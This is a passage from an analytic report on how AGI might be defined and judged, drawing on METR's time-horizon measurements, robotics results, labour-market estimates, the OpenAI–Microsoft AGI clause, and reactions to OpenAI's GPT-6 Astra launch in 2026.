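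That is faster than some of METR's own staff expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had joined METR by then, already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

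A 50 per cent horizon is still a long way from the reliability that unsupervised work needs. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and that β is 0.7, a value chosen for illustration. METR's formula then gives these horizons:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 95% | A little over 2 hours |
| 99% | About 25 minutes |

A firm might hand over week-long tasks if it can check the results, but should keep to tasks of about 25 minutes if it can't check them and can't tolerate failure in more than 1 per cent of cases. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But it expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the 99 per cent horizon in this example would reach 40 hours in about two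 years.

### How far to trust the horizons

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. For the task set it introduced in January, METR (2026) timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the times might lower the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Few tasks were also long enough to challenge the best models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

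The rate of growth is more dependable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could become 17 or 92.

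Equal proportional increases in the horizon don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent gains, which were all on longer tasks, more impressive than the early ones.

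METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. Each comes with full instructions and a result that software can score, and the human times are for capable newcomers rather than people who already know the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

The gap may be very large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used horizons extrapolated from general capability scores, not METR's direct measurements, so the extrapolation may explain some of the gap. Even so, a difference this large is a good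 reason not to read METR's figures as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

### Work that needs judgement

A person who gives an agent a well-specified task has already done part of the work by deciding what is worth doing and what counts as success. Open-ended research tests whether an agent can make those decisions itself. METR included some such tasks in its November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

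AI companies have made rapid progress in programming and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is when a researcher chooses a new direction. Models' weakness at such choices could therefore last longer than their remaining errors in code.

But AI can greatly speed up research without directing it. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This is compatible with the failed test designs if people choose the questions and AI does much of the work whose results they can check.

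On DeepMind's scale, the same model might work as an agent when it carries out a well-specified programming task and as a consultant when it helps decide what to program. Anyone who calls a system "highly autonomous" needs to specify the kind of work and how much time people spent setting the task and checking the result.

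## Physical work: what a system without a body leaves undone

A program can prepare a company's accounts without help, but it can't lift a patient or mend a roof. This is a serious gap under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work and makes no exception for manual work. Levels of AGI counts only non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues write that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. Writers on transformative AI ask only whether the economy changes, so a system without a body could qualify by designing enough new medicines for people to make and test.

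### Why DeepMind left bodies out

Morris and colleagues note that most definitions concentrate on non-physical tasks, and that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities. Neither is a strong reason to exclude physical tasks, because a common definition can still be wrong and physical skills are still skills even if machines lack them. A better argument is that a person paralysed from the neck down can be as intelligent as anyone else. That justifies excluding physical tasks from a scale of intelligence, but not from a definition based on work, since some work, such as repairing a roof, is physical.

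Morris and colleagues concede that a system may need a body to learn what it must know about the world for some cognitive tasks. For example, a system that has never handled wet plates might design a bad dishwasher. The system would then need a body for its training, but the definition still wouldn't require one. If one system learned about wet plates from a robot arm and another from video, and both designed equally good dishwashers, Levels of AGI would rate them the same.

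### OpenAI's robots

Morris and colleagues' only evidence that the charter leaves out robots is that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. This evidence is weak because OpenAI wrote the charter in 2018, when it still had a robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, dates the closure to 2020 and reports co-founder Wojciech Zaremba's later explanation that robot data was scarce and other methods offered a more efficient path to AGI. OpenAI could have chosen those methods for these reasons and still wanted robots eventually.

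OpenAI formed a new robotics team in 2024 and worked with the start-up Figure on AI for humanoid robots until February 2025, when it opened its own laboratory. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reports that by January 2026 about 100 people there were collecting data and training a robotic arm to do household chores. TMTPost's sources described the work as exploratory rather than central to the company's mission. OpenAI's job advertisement *Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics* described the team more ambitiously, as "pushing towards AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world settings". Altman has since said that OpenAI "will definitely do a humanoid", according to Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*.

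In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded the separate robotics team again, moving the researchers into its main research group and the hardware engineers into its applied division. The company told Shao that robotics was still a core part of its long-term vision, and that it had reorganised because general models such as Astra could now control robots directly. That explanation may be incomplete, because OpenAI is also under pressure to cut costs. But Altman still aims to show a humanoid in public in 2027, which suggests that the team's closure is weak evidence of whether OpenAI counts physical work.

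Altman seems to have counted physical work towards AGI, at least in July 2026. In a podcast that month, which 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reports in Chinese translation, he said AGI was very close but named two remaining gaps: models couldn't keep learning in real time, and they couldn't carry out complex physical tasks independently. He expected robotics to have its equivalent of the ChatGPT launch in two to three years.

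Five weeks later, OpenAI launched Astra as the start of the AGI era. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the lead in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and its demonstrations all take place on a screen. Whatever Altman had meant in July, the launch materials did not argue that Astra had closed the gap in physical work. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that a week after the launch, an OpenAI employee, Thijs Simonian, posted a video of Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

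### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

In 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could go into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, a test that a system without a body can't take. In Gary Marcus's variant, the system must be a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. AGI Society still included the coffee test among proposed tests of general intelligence in its review of the claims about Astra.

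A kitchen is a good test of generality because no developer can map every kitchen in advance. Most adults can make coffee in an unfamiliar one, even if the coffee is behind the cereal and the machine has an unmarked button that has to be held down. Making coffee would be an obvious task for critics to try on a supposed AGI, but Morris and colleagues excluded physical tasks.

Wozniak's coffee test requires a system both to work out how to make coffee and to make it, but an examiner could test the first ability separately. Suppose the system gets only a phone camera and has to direct a guest who has never made coffee. If the guest makes a drinkable cup, the system has shown everything the test requires except physical handling. This version would suit Levels of AGI. Wozniak's original suits the charter better, because a café pays its staff to actually make the coffee.

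### How much work can be done from home

The share of jobs that can be done from home is a rough measure of how much work needs no physical presence. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated this share for the United States at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They used surveys of what workers in each occupation do, and ruled out an occupation if, for example, it required daily work outdoors or if operating vehicles or equipment was very important to it. They counted all other occupations as ones that can be done from home.

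That left 37 per cent of jobs, which carried 46 per cent of wages. As a check, Dingel and Neiman each rated the occupations by their own judgement, and the average of their ratings gave lower figures. The shares vary widely between cities.

| Area | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| United States, from surveys | 37% | 46% |
| United States, from the economists' own ratings | 32% | 42% |
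| San Jose | 51% | 66% |
| San Francisco | 45% | 58% |
| Fort Myers, Florida | 28% | 34% |

A system that outperformed people at all of these jobs, but could do no others, would still fall short of "most" nationally, by 13 percentage points when measured by jobs and 4 when measured by wages. In San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the same system would meet the threshold when measured by wages.

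Dingel and Neiman call their estimate an upper bound, because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult. They counted 98 per cent of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to teach from home, which schools were then attempting. Without the teachers, the share of jobs that can be done from home would fall by about six percentage points. The share is also lower in poorer countries: under 25 per cent in Mexico and Turkey, compared with over 40 per cent in Sweden and the United Kingdom. The charter refers to humans, not Americans, so a worldwide count would leave a system without a body further from doing "most" economically valuable work. Such a system would probably also fail the part of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI that concerns the world's jobs.

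If OpenAI did mean to leave out physical work, the charter's threshold is much lower. "Most" would then mean more than half of the work people can do from home. That work accounts for 46 per cent of American wages, so a system could qualify by outperforming people in jobs that account for just over 23 per cent.

### Desk tasks and borrowed hands

Defenders of a system without a body can reply that physical jobs include desk work. Nurses write notes, builders prepare quotes and farmers fill in subsidy claims. If *h* is the percentage of work in jobs that people can do from home, the share of the remaining work that would have to consist of desk tasks to bring the total to half is

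(50 − *h*) ÷ (100 − *h*).

For jobs, that is 13 ÷ 63, or about 21 per cent of the working time in all the other occupations, if every job has the same hours. For wages, it is 4 ÷ 54, or a little over 7 per cent, if pay is spread evenly over a worker's time. Three hours of paperwork in a 40-hour week is 7.5 per cent, so a count of tasks weighted by pay could easily put the total above half. A count weighted by working time would do so only if the average cleaner, cook and carer did more than eight hours of desk work a week, which is much less likely.

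One survey result suggests that even the lower figure may be too high. Dingel and Neiman cite a finding by the economists Mas and Pallais that the median worker thought only 6 per cent of their job could feasibly be done from home. If half of all workers are at or below 6 per cent, they add at most 3 percentage points to the overall share, and the other half would have to average 94 per cent to bring it to 50. But some desk work can't be done from home. A nurse has to be on the ward to write up a patient's notes, though a program could write them from what it hears through a microphone.

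Counting tasks also makes the system look more independent than it would be. Dingel and Neiman warn that jobs people can do from home probably depend on jobs they can't. For example, an architect's drawings are worth much less if nobody can build the house.

Software can also direct a person's physical work. Suppose a plumber earns $40 an hour, and a novice earning $18 can do the same repair in the same time by following instructions through a headset. Labour now costs the customer $22 an hour less, so measured by pay, the software has replaced 55 per cent of the plumber's work without doing any of the physical part. That could sharply lower plumbers' wages, but it wouldn't show that the software outperforms plumbers. The repair still takes a person, and some of the plumber's skill is manual, so a novice following perfect instructions for soldering can still burn the joint.

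### Astra at the controls

Until recently, engineers who connected a language model to a robot usually used it only for planning. As Williams explains, Google's 2022 SayCan system could break "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to move the arm. The next year, Google further trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output movements directly. Specialised models of this kind have dominated the field since.

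Astra can control an arm without that extra training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on the simulated version of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms. Astra saw the scene through three cameras and chose where each gripper should go, and ordinary software converted its choices into joint movements. It attempted each of 42 tasks 50 times and succeeded in 22.5 per cent of the 2,100 attempts. The best of the 40 specialised systems on the public leaderboard succeeded in 19.3 per cent. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Astra also received a written description of each task.

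The average hides very different strengths.

| Simulated task | Astra | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Complete an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stack blocks as instructed | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra does best when the hard part of a task is understanding it, and worst when the hard part is the movement. While building the tower, it knocked over blocks already in place as it reached for the next one. Zhang and colleagues describe such failures as a lack of "physical commonsense", meaning an implicit grasp of contact, force and collisions. Morris and colleagues thought a system might need a body for this kind of knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that poor vision or the control software caused the failures.

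Results on real robot arms are similar. Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40 per cent success rate on real hardware. Astra was reliable at simple pick-and-place tasks, but it failed every time at some tasks that required exact alignment and sometimes gripped objects unsafely. *VICTR* (2026) also concludes, from a pilot study, that Astra plans well but specialised systems are still better at carrying out the plan.

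These scores are low but have risen fast. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with the same controls, and it succeeded in 0.9 per cent of attempts. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an Nvidia study in which an agent running Astra reached 74.8 per cent on another simulated benchmark, compared with 51 per cent for specialised models.

### Unfamiliar homes

The nearest large-scale equivalent of the coffee test is *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), a simulation with 365 everyday tasks and 2,500 kitchens. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) paired Astra with a specialised system, and the pair succeeded in 38.7 per cent of the kitchen trials. Astra was much better at navigation, scoring 92 per cent on a test of following spoken-style directions through buildings and 82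 per cent on a search for objects, though it made long detours during the search.

Other robots succeed far less often when the task is new. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve control systems for humanoids. The one that did best on unfamiliar tasks succeeded 25.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.2 per cent on tasks from its training. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a simulated test of everyday reasoning, none of the specialised systems exceeded 30 per cent on any task. On physical reasoning, success fell below 20 per cent when something hid the object.

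There is little evidence from real homes because each trial needs a robot, a room and somebody to reset it. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that published tests are often narrow and usually involve batches of fewer than 15 trials. Even 19 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent. *X2Real* (2026) recommends simulation as a complement to real trials for this reason, although real robots also have to cope with noisy sensors and delays.

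### Factories, warehouses and roads

Speed matters more in a factory than in a simulator, which testers can pause. Anthropic paused its simulator while models were thinking, because otherwise many would have failed by reacting too slowly. Galbot did the same, and spent roughly two and three-quarter hours waiting for 30 seconds of simulated movement, which took 250 requests to Astra at about 40 seconds each. On a real robot arm, Huxiu reports, each of Astra's decisions took 18.56 seconds, while a robot loading parts on a BMW production line has 37 seconds for the whole cycle, not quite enough for two such decisions. Putting a pen in a holder took Astra four hours and cost $55.

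Astra may be more useful in industry as a supervisor. When it vetted the movements that a specialised model proposed, the success rate rose from 5.8 to 25.8 per cent without any retraining, according to Huxiu. Even so, a warehouse needs far better reliability. At Astra's best real-world success rate, 19 in 20, a robot picking 100 items an hour would fail on about five of them, and somebody would have to sort them out. Russ Tedrake of MIT, whom O'Shei cites, also points out that robotics companies on factory floors collect data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce.

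Driving is further along. Waymo carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, and AGI Society points to published research that compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers. That research draws on ordinary traffic, which is a much more demanding test than a few dozen attempts with a block and a bowl. But even a fully self-driving car is narrow AI on DeepMind's grid.

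If the charter's plural "systems" lets specialised machines share the work, driverless taxis could do some of the physical work that Astra can't. Otherwise, a single system has to prepare the accounts, drive the taxi and pour the coffee.

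## Who decides that AGI has arrived

Between July 2019 and April 2026, OpenAI had a commercial reason to care exactly when AGI arrived, because its partnership with Microsoft treated technology from before and after that point differently. The partnership is the best-known case of two companies having to make a definition of AGI usable in a contract.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the arrangement through OpenAI's public statements. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but Willison points out that an agreement with these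 consequences needs a more concrete definition.

Public reporting and the companies' later statements suggest that, until 2025, OpenAI made the initial decision on whether it had achieved AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. If so, OpenAI stood to regain control of its technology by deciding that it had.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. Under the unpublished agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors.

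In October 2025, the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would now verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

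It is unclear from that statement whether the companies kept the $100 billion threshold in October or replaced it. A panel judging whether software could earn $100 billion would have needed accountants at least as much as computer scientists, which is a weak reason to suspect a different definition.

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI announced another set of terms with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel.

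| Date | What the companies stated | What the press reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI will license "pre-AGI technologies" | Microsoft's commercial rights end at AGI |
| December 2024 | Nothing about the definition in the 2023 agreement | AGI means the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | An independent panel will verify any declaration of AGI | |
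| February 2026 | The definition and process are unchanged | |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depend on technological progress | The AGI clause is dead |

Willison inferred from the wording about payments that the AGI clause was dead, but hedged with "as far as I can tell". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* stated without qualification that it was gone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, largely confirmed this in September, telling reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. The April announcement covers only models and products, and neither company has explained what happened to Microsoft's separate rights to research methods.

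The companies reportedly dropped the clause because of a contract concern, not because nobody could define AGI. The Decoder cites The Information's account that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. "Definitional alignment before capability alignment" rightly warns that the published terms don't reveal either company's motive.

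### Profit, growth and a million dollars

A threshold of $100 billion makes more sense as protection for investors than as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and under the reported definition Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI could pay those returns in full. If OpenAI had set the caps half as high, the threshold for the same software would have been $50 billion.

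Profit also depends on competition. Suppose two companies build identical systems, but one has no rivals and the other has five rivals selling copies for almost nothing. The first might be able to earn $100 billion and the second might not, so only the first would have an AGI under this definition. The definition requires only "the ability to generate" the profit, but it would be hard to know whether a system had that ability until it had earned the money.

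In February 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, associated true AGI with economic growth of 10 per cent. METR lists this beside the profit threshold as a definition based on economic effects. An economy that grows by 10 per cent a year doubles in a little over seven years. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so growth at that rate would add over $10 trillion in the first year, about a hundred times OpenAI's reported profit threshold. The two figures measure different things, but AGI in Nadella's sense would clearly arrive much later. A late arrival would also have suited Microsoft under the contract at the time, though that doesn't show why he chose the figure.

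Mustafa Suleyman's test also uses money, but it tests a single system, which must turn $100,000 into $1 million. The system would have to make that $900,000 profit about 111,000 times to reach $100 billion. Because the sum is smaller, an outsider could supply the money, check the bank statements and repeat the test on a rival's system, without access to a private contract or a company's accounts.

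However, one success would be weak evidence, because a system could pass by luck. A system that staked all $100,000 on a fair bet with a $1 million payout would have a one-in-ten chance of passing. If 50 companies entered systems that did nothing else, about five would pass. Requiring three successes in a row would cut the chance of passing by luck to one in a thousand. Even then, the test would only show skill at business, which a system could have without being able to teach a class or translate a novel.

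### Musk's claim about GPT-4

Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, sued the company in 2024. His complaint, which Siegler quotes, alleged that GPT-4 "is an A.G.I. algorithm" and therefore outside the exclusive licence that Microsoft had held since September 2020. If a court had agreed, Microsoft could have lost its right to the best model OpenAI had released.

Siegler expected Musk's lawyers to rely on a definition from Microsoft itself. Microsoft researchers had reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, but did not declare that AGI had arrived. The other definitions were of little use to Musk. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated ChatGPT as only Emerging AGI in 2023, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27 out of 100.

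None of the reported rulings decided whether GPT-4 was an AGI. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, finding that Musk had not shown he was likely to win (Fortune (2025)). In another order that year, she dismissed many of his claims but let him pursue the allegation that OpenAI obtained his donations by falsely promising to remain a non-profit, according to Courthouse News.

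The case that went to trial was a later one. Newsday described it as 17 months old in January 2026, so Musk must have filed it in about August 2024, some months after the complaint about GPT-4. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Gonzalez Rogers rejected his claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, but left the jury to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

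The lawsuit did not clarify what AGI means, because a jury can decide whether a company misled its donors without defining the term. Courts often have to interpret vague words, so a judge could have chosen a definition and heard evidence on whether GPT-4 met it.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after it announced the new terms with Microsoft. At a briefing before the launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

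He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". In a separate interview he was more direct: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Journalists disagreed about whether this was OpenAI's position or only Brockman's. Franzen reported that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI, and Axios reported that Brockman was leaving users to decide. Five days later, in *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief Friar (2026) called Astra the world's most intelligent model, which compares it with other models rather than with people.

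Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, would have had reason to challenge a weak one. By September 2026, Brockman could announce an AGI era without affecting the partnership's published terms. His sincerity isn't in question, but such an announcement is weaker evidence that AGI has arrived than a declaration that has to survive a challenge from Microsoft.

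Brockman mainly argued that Astra can use a computer much as a person does. In the company's early days, OpenAI researchers had discussed training such an agent to use only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Franzen reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

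That makes Astra useful in any office with ordinary software, because firms no longer need programmers to connect an AI system to each application. It is also relevant to generality, since so much desk work is done on a computer. But somebody would still need to check the results of a system that failed on more than a quarter of the tasks. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the company expected people to delegate more complex work while directing it "at a much higher level". A system used in this way is closer to a very capable assistant than to the "highly autonomous" system in OpenAI's charter.

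Sam Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, Information Age reports. Siegler agreed that it had become a marketing term but was disappointed that OpenAI would use it so flippantly. He thought another detail from the briefing, that earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, was arguably far more important.

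Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further than Brockman and wrote the following Monday that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is one of OpenAI's main partners, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors of the kind Nvidia sells. Huang knows the technology well, but his company also profits when customers believe that more processors lead to AGI. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to use a striking phrase. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the launch came ahead of a planned stock market listing, but adds that Brockman may well be right.

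### What researchers replied

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model was by multiple accounts a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because Astra builds explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, an approach he had recommended for almost a decade. But he didn't consider success on the ARC-AGI-3 games proof of AGI, and he expected many failures on open-ended work in the real world.

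Marcus had a more specific test, from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. The bet listed ten very different tasks and treated success on at least eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. The pass mark is still a judgement about how much generality is enough, but it is public, and the two men chose it and the tasks long before Astra existed, so neither could adjust them to suit the result.

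Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That would be a serious objection under Shane Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, which is designed to find such failures. It would matter much less under OpenAI's charter, because employers rarely pay for the things eight-year-olds can do. Legg thought the announcement was premature.

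Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to support the claim. Without a stable definition, though, nobody can establish that Astra isn't an AGI either.

The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel tried Astra and told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He valued the speed but thought it lacked a creative spark. For an employer, doing the same work faster may be enough to outperform a person, so Goertzel's complaint is more about Astra's intelligence than its usefulness at work. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to the amount of text and computing power that current models consume. He expects a truly intelligent system to have read far less than a person and to learn and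 reason much better.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate, so a barely articulate early model could be general, while a pocket calculator is narrow even though it is superhuman at arithmetic. On that view, Astra is a much better AGI than those earlier models.

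The consultancy Forrester also decided that AGI had arrived, by its own definition. The first of its four stages, "competent AGI", describes a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision" and can identify gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them (Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). A system confined to one domain would be narrow AI on DeepMind's grid, and one under close supervision would not be "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires. DeepMind also has a level called Competent AGI, but its standard is much higher than Forrester's.

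### Astra against the older tests

The AGI Society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra with earlier tests of general intelligence a week after the launch. Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so the society collected researchers' proposals, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, DeepMind's Levels of AGI and the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage.

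The society found results relevant to several of the proposed components of general intelligence. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other components.

The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which a machine passes if it can create something that its designers can't explain from its design. A newer model can reasonably be expected to do at least as well as its predecessors, but a direct test would be better because companies sometimes change a model's behaviour in ways that make it worse at a particular task.

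The society was stricter about a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution within days of the launch. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined work of several systems. That warning is right for Brockman's claim, which was about "this model". But the charter refers to "systems", so someone using its definition could try to count both.

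The comparison can't settle whether Astra is an AGI, because the tests measure different things and the society found no generally accepted test. It is useful mainly for showing which evidence is missing, which differs between the three main definitions.

| Definition | What someone would need to show | What is known about Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | It outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | It can finish some week-long software tasks, but OpenAI reports only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench's office workflows | A GDPval score, tests weighted by pay, and evidence on physical work and work with clients |
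| Levels of AGI (Competent) | It matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | It is very strong in mathematics and learns unfamiliar games efficiently | An agreed list of tasks, and comparisons with skilled adults on each, including metacognitive tasks |
| Transformative AI | It brings about a change comparable to the industrial revolution | Effects on the labour market were still muted in September 2026 | Several years of economic data, or proof that it could do most of the work of 2016 at human cost |

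Nobody has shown that Astra meets the charter's definition. The strongest case that it does would exclude physical work, and Astra would then have to outperform people in jobs that together account for just over 23 per cent of American wages. It might, but without a GDPval score, OpenAI's case relied on a collection of specialised benchmarks, as TechRepublic noted.

Competent AGI is harder to judge. Astra is probably above the median skilled adult at many cognitive tasks, and its results on unfamiliar games weaken one of the main doubts about earlier models. But a tester would still have to decide which tasks to include and how many Astra must pass. The answer is clearest for transformative AI, at least for now, because Astra had not transformed the economy by the end of 2026.

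Astra is also no longer the strongest model available. Newer models include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. By November, a version of Gemini 4 had overtaken the original Astra on Agents' Last Exam. Better models will improve the known results, but someone still has to make the missing comparisons with people.

### A procedure for judging the claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 preprint by the business researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a way to judge definitions instead of adding another. The test is whether independent, competent people could use a definition to reach a verdict that interested parties couldn't easily manipulate. The preprint rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria and deliberately doesn't add up the ratings.

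| Criterion | What a definition needs | OpenAI's charter | Levels of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | A test whose result competent people would agree on | Partial | Partial |
| Generality | Breadth across different fields that nobody can adjust after seeing the results | Partial | High |
| Autonomy | A clear statement of whether a system must be autonomous | Partial | High |
| Comparison | A precise standard, such as which humans | Partial | Partial |
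| Stability | A consistent meaning over time, with a record of any changes | Partial | Partial |

The charter gets partial ratings because it leaves out details such as how good the work must be and how much supervision is allowed. Levels of AGI rates higher on autonomy because it makes clear that a system doesn't need to be autonomous to qualify.

The rating for the Levels' generality seems too high. Under the paper's own rule, a definition gets only partial credit if somebody can choose or adjust the tasks when applying it. Without an agreed list, a developer could choose tasks that suit its system, so the Levels have much the same weakness as the charter on this criterion.

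The definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from François Chollet do best, with high ratings for testability, generality and comparison. The paper acknowledges that some users would weigh these criteria differently. A forecaster, for example, might prefer a definition that follows a measurable trend, and a safety regulator might accept some false alarms to get an early warning.

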